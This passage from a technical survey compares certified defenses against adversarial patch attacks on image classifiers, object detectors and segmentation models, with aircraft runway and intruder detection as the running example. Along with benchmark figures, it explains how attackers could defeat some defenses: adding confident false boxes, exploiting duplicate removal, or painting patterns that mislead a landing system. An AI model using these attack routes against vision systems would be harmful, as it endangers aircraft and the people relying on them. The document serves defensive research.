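Overestimating the patch size is safe but lowers certified accuracy. Masks prepared for patches 64 pixels wide, or 8.2% of the image, certified 46.1% of ImageNet images. Masks for patches 112 pixels wide, or a quarter of the image, certified 20.5%, with clean accuracy still above 80%. Like PatchGuard's window, the masks would have to cover a fixed patch at its largest apparent size, so certified accuracy would be lower from the start of the approach.

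The masks also have to suit the patch's shape. A square tarpaulin on the ground looks like a flat strip from an approaching aircraft, and masks made for squares of the same area may not hide it. Xiang and colleagues found six rectangles that together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, from a full-width strip to a full-height one. With masks for all six, certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for 1% squares alone. It was 45.8% for two separate 1% squares, where the network must classify the image correctly under every combination of four masks.

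Masks can also hide the object, which is why images with larger objects were generally easier to certify in the PatchCleanser experiments. If a set of masks covers every possible 32-pixel patch, one of them will always completely hide an object of that size. With the 36 masks in the example above, two neighbouring masks can together hide any object up to 65 pixels wide and 32 pixels high, wherever it is. The network's output then depends only on the surroundings. Taxiways and approach lights might still indicate a runway, but an aircraft against empty sky would leave nothing to detect, so an intruder of that size cannot be certified. As with vote counting, the object has to be roughly twice as wide as the patch, unless it is taller than the patch.

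All of these results are for classification. An image classifier returns one label, so it is easy to check whether the labels for two masked images match. A detector returns a list of boxes, which may shift a little under every mask, and the proof above doesn't define agreement between boxes. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) comes closer to detection by extending the two rounds to classifiers that list every kind of object in an image, but these classifiers still don't locate the objects.

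### PatchCURE: masking inside the network

PatchCleanser runs the whole network for every mask. PatchCURE avoids most of this work by splitting the network into two parts. The front part processes the image once, and its small receptive fields ensure that the patch can affect only a limited block of features. The defense then masks these features instead of the pixels, so only the back part, which can combine information from the whole image, has to run for every mask. A covering mask set for the affected block gives the same proof as before.

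In the fastest version, almost the entire transformer is in the front part. The network divides the image into seven strips, each 32 pixels wide, and exchanges information only within a strip. A 32-pixel patch touches at most two neighbouring strips, and a mask two strips wide has only six possible positions. The back part does little more than average the features and apply a final classification layer, so repeating it takes almost no computation.

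The table shows ImageNet results that Xiang and colleagues measured on one graphics card. They retrained PatchCleanser without the extra training images that the original version used, and this lowered its scores slightly.

| Defense | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified, 2% patch (%) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT-B | 83.7 | 0 | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |
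| PatchCleanser, fastest setting | 82.0 | 55.1 | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 6 of 12 | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 12 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |

The fastest PatchCURE version is nearly as fast as the undefended network and about 90 times faster than PatchCleanser, but its certified accuracy is 17 points lower than PatchCleanser's. The width of the strips probably accounts for much of this loss. Two masks can hide four of the seven strips, so a certificate requires the network to recognize the image from the remaining three. This version also loses certified accuracy faster than the others as patches grow.

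PatchCleanser in its most robust setting took 461 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for a camera that takes ten images a second. The fastest PatchCURE version took about 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough. Both figures come from a workstation graphics card, and the researchers leave versions for embedded hardware to future work.

### What one round of masks can prove

Minority Reports needs only one round of masking. It returns an answer if the predictions for all masked images match and raises an alert otherwise. If the network classifies the clean image correctly under each mask, then on any patched version, the mask that hides the patch still gives the correct answer, so the method either returns that answer or raises an alert. This is certified attack detection, and it is easier to achieve than recovery because the network doesn't have to be correct under pairs of masks. With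 the same network and masks as PatchCleanser, Minority Reports certified 74.3% of ImageNet images against 2% patches, compared with about 62% for recovery.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) aims to recover the correct label in a single round of masking. Its masks hide every patch position at least k times, usually six. If predictions on the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defense assumes that label comes from the k masks that hid the patch and returns it. If no label appears exactly k times, it returns the most common one. On ImageNet, the paper reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy against 2% patches, the latter 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

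The paper's four theorems concern the number of masks needed for this coverage. None proves that the voting rule returns the correct label, and in the worst case it doesn't. By the paper's formula, 48-pixel masks and 32-pixel patches require 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Suppose six hide the patch and give "runway". The attacker designs the patch so that one more mask also gives "runway" and the other 1,169 give "road". "Runway" now appears seven times, no label appears exactly six times, and the defense returns "road". A smaller patch could cause the same problem by accident, since more than six masks would hide it.

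CertMask's 75.5% is very close to the 74.3% for Minority Reports and probably reflects the same weaker guarantee. Results for different values of k support this reading. Against 3% patches, the reported certified accuracy was highest, at 78.6%, with k = 1, where any label that appears exactly once can win, a condition an attacker can easily imitate. The claim of greater efficiency also needs qualification. CertMask's computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but it needs 1,176 calls for every image, whereas PatchCleanser usually needs about 40.

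CrossCert (2024) detects attacks by comparing the outputs of different certified recovery defenses. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses only single masks but addresses a weakness of Minority Reports and its successors, which cannot certify a clean image if even one masked version of it gets a wrong label. The best of these methods fail to certify about a quarter of ImageNet images for this reason.

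HiCert also uses the network's confidence in each label, a score between 0 and 1. The defender chooses a threshold τ. HiCert certifies a clean image if every masked version with a wrong label has confidence below τ. In operation, it raises an alert if any masked version gets a different label from the unmasked image, or gets the same label with confidence below τ.

Suppose a patch makes the network give a wrong answer. The mask that hides the patch produces the same image as it would without the attack, so the attacker cannot change the network's label or confidence on that image. If the label is correct, it differs from the wrong answer and HiCert raises an alert. If the label is wrong, the certificate guarantees low confidence, so HiCert raises an alert either because the label differs from the network's original answer or because it matches with too little confidence.

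On ImageNet with 2% patches, HiCert reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy from 9.1 points for the best earlier method to 0.1, but it raises more alerts. At τ = 0 the method works like Minority Reports, and at τ = 1 it raises an alert on every image. The extra alerts could be a problem for a landing system, because networks tend to be less confident about small or hazy objects, such as a runway several kilometres away. HiCert also doesn't help with an aircraft that fits behind a single mask. With the aircraft covered, the network would probably predict empty sky with high confidence, which rules out the certificate.

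### Certificates for an image that may already be patched

The certificates described so far are test-set statistics. They don't show which of the images seen in operation are protected.

A defense can check the two-mask condition on an incoming image by using the network's own answer in place of the true label. This works for some clean images, but it fails if a patch has changed the network's answer, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original answer and the two answers then differ. The defense may still return the correct label, but it can't certify it.

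A run-time certificate is possible in principle because patching is symmetrical. If the incoming image is a patched version of some clean image, the clean image is also a patched version of the incoming one, with the original pixels as the patch. A proof that the answer would stay the same for every patched version of the incoming image therefore covers the unknown clean image, so the system would have given the same answer without the attack. Yatsura and colleagues used this symmetry in 2023.

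The difficulty is that the proof has to allow a second patch on top of the one already there. In MRCert, Zhou and colleagues handle this by using different numbers of masks for different inputs:

- If all two-mask versions get the same label as the unmasked image, MRCert treats the image as clean and returns that label. It issues a certificate if all three-mask versions agree as well.
- Otherwise, it looks for one mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added. It treats the image as having one patch and returns the label under that mask. For a certificate, there must be a mask whose label survives any three more.
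- If this also fails, it looks for a pair of masks whose label survives any two more, and returns that label without a certificate. If there is no such pair, it returns the network's original answer.

On a clean test image, the researchers can check in advance whether every patched version will receive the correct label and a certificate. This requires the model to give the correct label under all combinations of four masks, the same condition that PatchCleanser needs to withstand two patches. The table gives ImageNet results in percent. The smoothing defense is the strongest one from the CrossCert work, which also allows run-time certificates.

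| Patch width | Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified on clean images | Certified on every patched version too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels (0.5%) | PatchCURE | 81.6 | 63.5 | impossible |
| 16 pixels (0.5%) | Smoothing, from CrossCert | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
| 16 pixels (0.5%) | MRCert | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| 32 pixels (2%) | PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 | impossible |
| 32 pixels (2%) | Smoothing, from CrossCert | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
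| 32 pixels (2%) | MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

Fewer classes make the task much easier. For 66.7% of ImageNette images, MRCert guaranteed that every version with a 32-pixel patch would receive a certificate. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images each from ImageNet and ImageNette with real patches of this size. The undefended network misclassified all of them, while MRCert returned a correct, certified answer for 24.8% of the ImageNet images and 80.2% of the ImageNette ones.

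Suppose an aircraft used such a system to check whether a runway was in view. If the system certified the answer "runway", that answer would not depend on a patch, provided there was at most one and it was no larger than assumed. The answer could still be wrong, because if the network mistakes a road for a runway on the clean image, MRCert can certify that mistake. The certificate would also be void if the aircraft had come close enough for the patch to take up more of the image than assumed, and the output would not show this.

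A missing certificate would be too weak a sign of an attack to serve as an alarm, since MRCert certified fewer than 40% of clean ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image. A landing system could instead give more weight to certified frames and require one every few seconds, but speed is an obstacle even to this. Certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. An aircraft on approach covers 170 m in that time.

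For an intruder detector, a certified "no aircraft" would be misleading because the system would have to miss any real aircraft that fits inside the assumed patch. The certificate guarantees that the answer stays "no aircraft" whatever an attacker puts in the patch, including a perfect picture of an aircraft, and a real aircraft of the same size could produce exactly the same pixels. Certificates against hiding attacks avoid this conflict because they guarantee only that the system still finds real objects, so a patch can still create false ones.

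## How the proofs carry over to object detectors

A certificate for a classifier only has to cover a single label. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on robust detectors, points out that a certificate for a detector must also account for the positions of the boxes, the matching of boxes to objects, and any processing that follows.

Scanning an image with a certified classifier and drawing a box wherever it recognizes something lets errors add up, so Xiang and Mittal decided against this approach when they designed DetectorGuard. An 8 by 8 feature window has 1,681 positions on DetectorGuard's 48 by 48 grid. If the classifier misclassified background as an object at only 1% of them, it would make about 17 such errors per image, and the certified classifiers of 2021 were far less accurate than that.

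An attacker can also exploit the way detectors remove duplicates. Detectors often find the same object several times, and most of them use non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. If the attacker creates a very confident box that fits the object badly, the good box can be deleted. Masking makes the problem worse because each masked image produces its own list of boxes, and the attacker may control every list from an image where the patch is still visible.

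### DetectorGuard

DetectorGuard runs a base detector and a robust classifier on the same image and compares the results. The classifier estimates only whether some object is present at each location, a quantity called objectness. The defense has five steps:

1. BagNet, with 33-pixel receptive fields, turns the image (resized to 416 by 416 pixels) into a grid of 48 by 48 features. Each feature has a score for every class, and the defense sets negative scores to zero.
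2. A window of 8 by 8 features slides over the grid. At each position, the defense combines the scores inside the window into one score per class and adds these to every cell in the window.
3. For each cell, the defense takes the highest total of any object class and marks the cell if this total exceeds a threshold.
4. If a box from the base detector contains marked cells, the defense treats them as explained and clears them.
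5. If the remaining marked cells include a dense cluster, the defense raises an alert. Otherwise, it returns the base detector's boxes unchanged.

By default, a cluster must contain a cell with at least 24 marked cells among the 29 within a distance of three (counting itself), so a few scattered errors don't cause an alert.

This design tolerates most of the classifier's mistakes. If BagNet overlooks an object that the base detector has found, the box still passes through. If BagNet confuses a bicycle with a motorbike, it still marks the cell. Only a cluster of false marks on empty background causes a false alert, and a high threshold makes such clusters rare. Xiang and Mittal could therefore combine an inaccurate classifier with a good detector and lose less than one point of AP on clean images.

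The proof considers one patch position at a time. The position determines which features the patch can touch. The attacker can lower the scores of those features, but not below zero, because of the clipping in step 1. The certification procedure sets them all to zero and recalculates the grid. No attack from this position can produce a lower total in any cell, so if the marked cells inside the object's true box still form a cluster, the attacker cannot break it up. Two outcomes remain:

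- The base detector returns no box that covers any of these cells. The cluster stays unexplained and the defense raises an alert.
- The base detector returns a box that covers some of them, which counts as detecting part of the object.

The object has a certificate if this holds for every allowed patch position and if the base detector finds the object in the clean image. The proof needs no assumption about how the base detector behaves under attack, since both outcomes are acceptable.

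The guarantee doesn't cover the class label, because step 3 discards it. A patch that makes the base detector label a car as a pedestrian therefore goes unnoticed. If the defense required the labels to match, any confusion between similar classes could cause a false alert. This limitation doesn't affect a detector whose only class is "runway".

The loose treatment of position matters more. If an attacker gets the base detector to draw one box around the whole image, that box explains every marked cell and the defense raises no alert. The proof also works in grid cells instead of pixels. A box covers every feature whose receptive field it touches, so a box up to about 32 pixels away from an object can still explain some of the object's cells. That distance is small relative to a nearby car but several times the width of a distant aircraft.

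### ObjectSeeker's masks

ObjectSeeker does not use a robust classifier, which Xiang and colleagues identify as the main limit on DetectorGuard's performance. It draws k vertical and k horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced. Each line gives two masks, one hiding each side of the image. An ordinary detector then processes the 4k masked images and the original. With the default of k = 30, this takes 121 detector calls per image.

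ObjectSeeker's masks don't depend on the patch's size or shape. Any line that doesn't cross the patch leaves it entirely on one side, and the mask for that side removes it. Unlike PatchCleanser, ObjectSeeker therefore runs the same way for all patch sizes, and only its certificates are specific to a particular size.

How much of the object remains visible depends on the patch's location. A far-patch is more than 10% of the image away from the object, and 30 lines are spaced about 3% apart, so there is always a line between the two, and at least one mask removes the patch and leaves the object whole. An over-patch is harder because it covers part of the object. If the object is d pixels wide, the patch p pixels wide and the lines s pixels apart, a patch over the middle of the object leaves (d − p)/2 pixels on either side, and the mask may hide up to s of these. The detector has to recognize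 the object from the remaining strip, or from a similar strip above or below the patch.

The next task is to turn the boxes from 121 images into a short list. Xiang and colleagues call the boxes from the original image base boxes and those from the masked images masked boxes. ObjectSeeker keeps a masked box only if its confidence is high. In one of the paper's settings, a cutoff of 0.5 for base boxes corresponds to 0.9 for masked boxes. Two steps follow:

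- **Filtering.** ObjectSeeker removes a masked box if a base box with the same label covers more than a share τ of it. The default is τ = 0.6.
- **Merging.** It groups the remaining masked boxes when one covers at least about 90% of another, and replaces each group with a single box around all of them.

The output consists of all base boxes and the merged boxes. On a clean image, the base box around a motorbike covers the smaller boxes that the detector drew around the motorbike's visible parts, so the smaller boxes are removed and only the base box remains. If a patch hides the motorbike in the original image, no base box covers the smaller boxes, and the merged box appears in the output.

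Filtering uses the covered share instead of IoU because masked boxes often contain only part of an object. A box around the front half of the motorbike has an IoU of only 0.5 with the box around the whole motorbike, but the larger box covers the smaller one completely.

### Why one good box is enough

Let G be the true box of an object and M a masked box from an image in which the mask hides the whole patch. That masked image contains nothing the attacker changed, so M is on the list whatever the patch looks like. But the attacker may control all the base boxes and many other masked boxes, and can use them to interfere with the filtering.

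Suppose a base box B removes M. It must then cover more than τ·|M| of M's area, where |M| is the area of M. Some of this may lie outside the true box, but no more than the part of M that is outside G, written |M \ G|. The rest must lie inside G. Dividing by the area of the true box gives

IoA(G, B) > (τ·|M| − |M \ G|) / |G|

L denotes the right-hand side. If no base box removes M, then M itself covers a fraction (|M| − |M \ G|)/|G| of the object, which is at least L because τ ≤ 1. Merging can only enlarge a box, so in every case some output box covers at least a fraction L of the object.

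For each allowed patch region, the procedure searches for a mask that hides the patch and still yields a box with L above T. If it finds one for every region, it certifies the object for threshold T.

As an example, take a square image 620 pixels wide, which has a line every 20 pixels. A runway occupies columns 300 to 400 and rows 300 to 360, an area of 6,000 pixels. A patch 40 pixels wide, or 0.4% of the image, lies over its right end and starts at column 370. The nearest line to the left of the patch is at column 360, and the mask for that line hides everything to the right of it. From the visible part, the detector draws a box from column 290 to column 360, at the correct height. This box has an area of 4,200 pixels, of which 600 lie outside the runway, so

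L = (0.6 × 4,200 − 600) / 6,000 = 0.32

This box covers 60% of the runway. The attacker could remove it by making the detector draw a base box from column 290 to just past column 332. That base box covers slightly more than 60% of the masked box and slightly more than 32% of the runway, as the formula predicts.

A patch in the middle of the runway is the hardest for the defense to handle. If the patch covers columns 330 to 370, the nearest usable lines are at columns 320 and 380, which leaves a strip of runway 20 pixels wide at each end. The detector has to recognize a runway from one of these strips, and even a perfect box around the strip gives an L of only 0.12.

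### What an IoA guarantee is worth

With the default threshold T = 0, L only has to be above 0, which happens whenever less than 60% of the masked box lies outside the object. This standard can be lower than the IoU above 0.5 required for ordinary detection. In one test on KITTI, a set of road images, ObjectSeeker certified 82.3% of objects against far-patches at a clean recall of only 80%.

ObjectSeeker can also certify IoA thresholds above 0, which DetectorGuard cannot. But L can never exceed τ, since even a perfect masked box gives L = τ. With the default τ, no object can be certified for an IoA of 0.6 or more, however far away the patch is. A higher τ raises this limit but leaves more duplicates in the output.

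If T is positive, a landing system can extend the box by a fixed multiple of its size and be sure of including the whole runway, but if T = 0, no multiple is large enough. A box that covers more than a share T of the runway's area also covers more than T of its width and of its height. The part it misses on any side is therefore less than (1 − T)/T times the box's own width or height, so adding this much on every side is sufficient. The resulting crop is three times as wide and as high as the box at T = 0.5, and almost 16 times as wide and as high at T = 0.12, the value in the example.

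A larger crop makes the key-point stage's task harder and may contain the patch. The key-point network receives the original, unmasked pixels, so a pattern painted on the runway could still cause it to misplace the corners. ObjectSeeker's certificate does not cover this second network.

Because IoA doesn't penalize oversized boxes, an attacker could also add a huge box to one of the masked images, and merging would combine it with the correct one. For an intruder detector, the merged box would be little more useful than an alert without a position.

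Xiang and colleagues compare the two kinds of defense to show that IoA is a weak requirement. A system like DetectorGuard could replace each alert with boxes of every class around the entire image, and each of its certificates would then count as certified recovery under IoA. ObjectSeeker's advantage over such a system is that its boxes are usually sensible, especially on clean images.

### A stronger guarantee for distant patches

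In an appendix, Xiang and colleagues describe a version of ObjectSeeker that certifies IoU, but only against far-patches. It treats masked boxes differently depending on how close they are to the mask. If a box is more than 5% of the image's width and height away from the mask, it probably shows a whole object. Good boxes of this kind should be nearly identical when they show the same object, so the defense removes one only if its IoU with another box is above 0.8. Boxes near the mask may show only part of an object, and the defense handles them as before.

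The proof again asks how badly a box B can fit the object if it is similar enough to remove a good masked box M. Three areas matter: a is the part of the true box that M misses, b is the part that M covers, and c is the part of M outside the true box. In the worst case, B includes all of c and as little as possible of b. This gives

IoU(G, B) > (τ·b − (1 − τ)·c) / (a + b + c)

Suppose a patch is far from the runway in the example, and the detector draws a masked box of the right size but 5 pixels too far to the right. Then a = 300, b = 5,700 and c = 300. With τ = 0.8, the bound is 4,500/6,300, or about 0.71. This is above the paper's threshold of 0.5, so the runway is certified against this patch.

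An IoU above 0.5 also limits the box to less than twice the runway's area, which rules out boxes around the whole image. For an intruder, this would give the controller a usable position. The method doesn't extend to patches on or near the object, because the masks that remove them usually cut into the object too, and the remaining boxes differ too much to compare by IoU. Xiang and colleagues call a certified IoU for all patch locations, without alerts, the ultimate goal for the field.

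### False objects

Neither defense rules out false boxes. ObjectSeeker may even make them easier to create because, to avoid losing real objects, it keeps every box that it can't identify as a duplicate. The patch is visible in many of the 120 masked images. If it produces a confident "runway" box in just one of them, that box reaches the output unless a base box covers most of it. The certificate guarantees that one box in the list is good, but the landing system can't use the certificate to identify that box.

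Both papers suggest checking each box with a second classifier and deleting those that appear to show only background. Xiang and Mittal present this as an empirical defense, without proof. It should work best if the patch takes up little of the false box. If the patch fills most of it, they consider the result acceptable, since the detector has correctly located the patch and a patch has no correct label. For a landing system, however, labeling a patch on the ground as "runway" would be a serious error.

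### Certifying pixels instead of boxes

Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, for example as "runway", "grass" or "sky", so it avoids having to match and merge boxes. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) presented the first patch certificates for this task. Its method, Demasked Smoothing, works with any segmentation model.

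For certified recovery, the method divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and creates five masked versions. The first version shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each column is visible in only one version. An inpainting model fills in the hidden columns. The segmentation model then labels all five reconstructions, and each pixel gets the label with the most votes.

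A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two of the five versions. If all five agree on a pixel's label for the clean image, at least three will still agree after the attack. Three votes out of five are a majority, so that pixel has a certificate.

The attack-detection variant applies the single-mask approach of Minority Reports to each pixel. It hides one column at a time, keeps the ordinary model's output, and raises an alert for each pixel whose label changes in at least one masked version.

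Both variants need inpainting because segmentation models tend to treat blank areas as objects. Without it, the share of pixels certified against 1% patches in the attack-detection variant fell from 62.9% to 21.2%. The table shows the main results in percent for ADE20K, a 150-class set of everyday scenes. Mean IoU is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. Large classes are those that fill, on average, more than 20% of the images they appear in.

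| | Attack detection, 1% patch | Recovery, 0.5% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU on clean images | 53.1 (unchanged) | 24.9 |
| Pixels both correct and certified | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Certified recall, large classes | 57.3 | 41.3 |
| Certified recall, all classes | 32.6 | 13.0 |
| False alerts among correct pixels | 20.0 | none |

Pixel certificates appeal for runways mainly because they protect against both missed and false runways. No patch can hide a pixel certified as "runway" or create a false runway at a pixel certified as "grass". Box certificates don't offer this two-way protection. Pixels without a certificate remain open to both errors, so Yatsura and colleagues could not calculate a useful bound on the total area of false predictions.

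Like MRCert from Zhou and colleagues, the recovery variant can certify pixels in flight. It certifies each pixel that receives the same label in all five versions of an incoming image, which would show where the predicted runway is reliable. To estimate how often attacked images would still receive certificates, Yatsura and colleagues tested the method against two patches at once, which requires at least nine masks. They certified 42% of pixels for patches covering only 0.1% of the image.

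Small objects are again the main obstacle. A square patch covering 0.5% of a square image is about 7% as wide as the image, and each column is the same width. A runway narrower than three columns, or 21% of the image's width, touches at most four of them. At least one of the five versions then shows no part of the runway, and the inpainting model would have to generate it in the right place. Attack detection is less demanding because each mask hides only one column, but a mask can still completely hide a runway narrower than the patch. An intruder is usually far too small for either variant.

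The method is also slow. Certifying the 2,000 validation images for recovery took 1.2 hours on five graphics cards, or about 11 seconds of graphics-card time per image. Nobody appears to have tried it on runway images. Grass, asphalt and straight edges may be easier to reconstruct than the cluttered rooms and streets of ADE20K, and a runway model would need only a few classes.

### Certified detectors since 2022

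ObjectSeeker seems to be the latest certified defense that protects boxes against patches. The benchmark study *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares eleven defenses, of which only DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker are certified. Some of the uncertified defenses kept a higher AP under the attack used in the comparison, but they offer no guarantee against other attacks. The study criticizes the certificates' narrow assumptions, particularly about the number of patches. To remove two patches, ObjectSeeker has to combine its masks in pairs, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

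Median Smoothing, from 2020, also certifies detectors. It runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of the results. It guarantees both box positions and labels but, like other noise-based smoothing, only against small changes and not against patches. It is also slow, and Xiang and Mittal report that it lowered AP by more than 10% on COCO, a standard detection dataset.

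*LipSSD* also describes work on formal verification, which calculates the worst possible IoU over a set of allowed image changes. So far, this works only for single-object detectors and not for large models. The single-object limit matters less for runways than for street scenes, since an approach image often contains just one runway. Model size is a bigger obstacle, and it also limited the first patch certificates for classifiers. The paper's own method limits how strongly a detector's output can react to small changes in the image, but the paper tests this only against known attacks and does not present it as a certified defense.

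Ad_YOLO+ is closer to the aviation problem, since its training data include images taken from drones. Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025) report in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* that it achieves 74.63% "robust provable accuracy" against square patches anywhere in the image. They used adversarial training. They placed adversarial patches on objects in the training images, usually covering 30% of the object's box, and taught a YOLOv5 detector to recognize the patches as an additional class alongside the objects.

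This training provides no proof by itself. Gu and colleagues note that adversarial training in general mainly blocks attacks similar to those seen in training and leaves a model open to new ones. They also describe a procedure for verifying robustness, but Ad_YOLO+ lacks the features the other proofs depend on. It processes the whole image at once, so nothing limits how far a patch's influence can spread, and it doesn't compare masked versions of the image. Without a bound that covers all patch contents, the 74.63% is a test result and isn't comparable to certified recall.

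## Measurements on general image benchmarks

DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker are the only defenses for bounding-box detectors with published certified recall against patches. Both papers report results on three image datasets. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes of everyday objects, COCO has 80, and KITTI consists of street scenes taken from a car. The VOC and COCO test sets contain about 5,000 images each. For KITTI, both papers merge the labels into three classes (car, pedestrian and cyclist) and hold back 20% of the 7,481 images for testing.

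### Certified recall at a fixed clean recall

Xiang and colleagues compared the two defenses under the same conditions. The attacker has one square patch covering 1% of the image. A certificate has to hold for every patch position of the given type (far, close or over), and a detection counts if it overlaps the object at all.

The researchers set each confidence cutoff so that the detector found 80% of the objects on clean VOC and KITTI images, and 60% on COCO, which is harder. The table gives their results in percent, with YOLOR as the base detector. ObjectSeeker's certificates here cover the class label, which DetectorGuard cannot guarantee.

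| Dataset | Defense | Clean AP (IoU 0.5) | False alerts (share of images) | Certified, far-patch | Certified, close-patch | Certified, over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | None | 94.3 | – | – | – | – |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 92.9 | none | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 5.2 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| COCO | None | 70.3 | – | – | – | – |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 69.3 | none | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
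| COCO | DetectorGuard | 69.6 | 2.4 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| KITTI | None | 93.2 | – | – | – | – |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 92.9 | none | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 0.2 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

For 82% of VOC objects, ObjectSeeker's proof fails for at least one patch position on the object. There may or may not be an attack that works at that position.

On KITTI, ObjectSeeker's certified recall against far-patches is higher than the clean recall of 80% because any overlap between a box and the object is enough for a certificate. A box around the front third of a van has an IoU of about 0.33, so the van counts as missed on the clean image, but the same box can be enough to certify it. DetectorGuard's certificates require a correct detection on the clean image, so its certified recall cannot exceed its clean recall.

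The choice of base detector affects how many objects ObjectSeeker can certify, even when ordinary AP is similar. Xiang and colleagues repeated the tests with Swin, a slower two-stage detector. On VOC, Swin's AP is slightly lower than YOLOR's (93.9% against 94.3%), but ObjectSeeker certified 68.0% of objects against far-patches with Swin and 58.9% with YOLOR. On KITTI, the certified share was lower with Swin than with YOLOR, at 68.8%. Certification depends on how well a detector detects objects in a partly blank image, which ordinary AP doesn't measure.

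DetectorGuard's low scores come mainly from its robust classifier. Xiang and Mittal replaced the base detector with a hypothetical one that makes no mistakes on clean images. Even with that detector and a smaller patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or 0.6% of the image, DetectorGuard certified only 28.6% of VOC objects against far-patches and 8.3% against over-patches. Shrinking the patch to 8 by 8 pixels raised the over-patch figure by only 2.8 percentage points.

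### The cost on clean images

Both defenses reduce AP only slightly. ObjectSeeker loses 1.4 points on VOC, 1.0 on COCO and 0.3 on KITTI. DetectorGuard's loss is similar, and its AP already accounts for false alerts, since Xiang and Mittal count every object in a falsely flagged image as missed.

However, these scores use an IoU threshold of 0.5, which a loosely fitting box can meet. If a runway's true box measures 100 by 40 pixels, a predicted box of 100 by 79 pixels that contains it has an IoU of 0.506 and counts as fully correct. A landing system that looks for runway corners inside the box needs a tighter fit. Xiang and colleagues give no AP at a stricter threshold.

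The loss may stay small, because on a clean image ObjectSeeker returns the base detector's boxes unchanged, so they fit as well as before. Its AP falls because some boxes from masked images remain after pruning as extra detections. At an IoU of 0.5, a few of these may count as correct because they cover most of an object that the base detector missed. Fewer would count as correct at 0.75, so the loss could be somewhat larger there.

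AP also averages over all confidence cutoffs, while a deployed system uses one. On VOC, ObjectSeeker's precision is slightly below YOLOR's in the range where precision exceeds 85%, and nearly the same elsewhere. A landing aid would have to operate in that high-precision range, where the defense reduces precision most.

Tight boxes are harder to guarantee under attack. The version of ObjectSeeker that certifies an IoU above 0.5 works only against far-patches. With YOLOR, it certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects, at almost the same clean AP as the standard version. With Swin, the VOC figure was 34.9%, about half of what Swin reached under the looser IoA standard. Swin's boxes probably shift more than YOLOR's when part of the image is blank.

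DetectorGuard raises a false alert when its classifier mistakes background for an object or notices a real object that the detector missed. The error-free detector misses no objects, so only the first kind of false alert can occur with it. On VOC, DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 0.9% of images with the error-free detector and on 4.0% with YOLOv4. Most of the additional alerts probably come from objects that YOLOv4 missed. Xiang and Mittal count these alerts as false because no patch is present, but a crew might well want to know about the missed objects.

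On KITTI the rates were 1.5% and 1.7%, so nearly all the alerts came from background. A stricter threshold for marking objects reduces these alerts but also lowers certified recall. In the later comparison by Xiang and colleagues, DetectorGuard had an alert rate of 0.2% on KITTI and certified 0.7% of objects against over-patches. If errors were independent, even half that alert rate, 0.1%, would cause a false alert on more than half of all approaches.

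### Larger patches, other shapes and a second patch

Xiang and colleagues enlarged the patch from 1% to 10% of the image without changing ObjectSeeker's settings. Certified recall declined gradually against over-patches and barely changed against far-patches and close-patches.

The difference comes from the masks. If a line runs between the patch and the object, that line's mask removes the whole patch whether it covers 1% or 10% of the image, so only the position of the patch's edge nearest the object matters. When the patch is on the object, a larger patch leaves less of the object visible.

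Patch shape has little effect for the same reason. For rectangles covering 1% of the image, with aspect ratios from 16:1 to 1:16, certified recall on VOC stayed between 58.8% and 58.9% against far-patches and between 46.6% and 46.7% against close-patches. Against over-patches it ranged from 16.8% to 21.3%. The flattened appearance of a tarpaulin on the ground should therefore not make it harder for ObjectSeeker to defend against.

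A far-patch must be far from the runway along both axes. A patch directly below a runway shares some image columns with it, so it counts as a close-patch even at the bottom of the image. No vertical line separates such a patch from the whole runway, so the defense has to rely on a horizontal one. The close-patch figures therefore apply to patches on the ground just short of the runway.

Two patches do more damage than one larger patch. In a small trial on 200 VOC images, Xiang and colleagues allowed two square patches of 0.5% each, the same total area as before. ObjectSeeker certified 51.7% of objects against far-patches, 24.6% against close-patches and 5.1% against over-patches. These figures are optimistic because the researchers checked only one in 2,500 possible pairs of positions, and an object that passes at all of those could still fail at another. They also used only 40 single masks,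 because the defense has to try them in pairs, giving up to 820 combinations.

DetectorGuard shows the same pattern. In a trial on 50 VOC images, again with an error-free base detector, it certified 8.7% of objects against one 32-pixel over-patch but only 5.0% against two 16-pixel patches, which together have half the area. For far-patches, the second patch made no difference. Xiang and Mittal argue that several patches help an attacker mainly when they are all close to the object. A single larger patch can then cover them, and a certificate for that patch can be used instead. This works for two markings side by side on a fuselage, but a patch large enough to cover markings at opposite wingtips would cover the whole aircraft.

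### Small objects and stricter overlap

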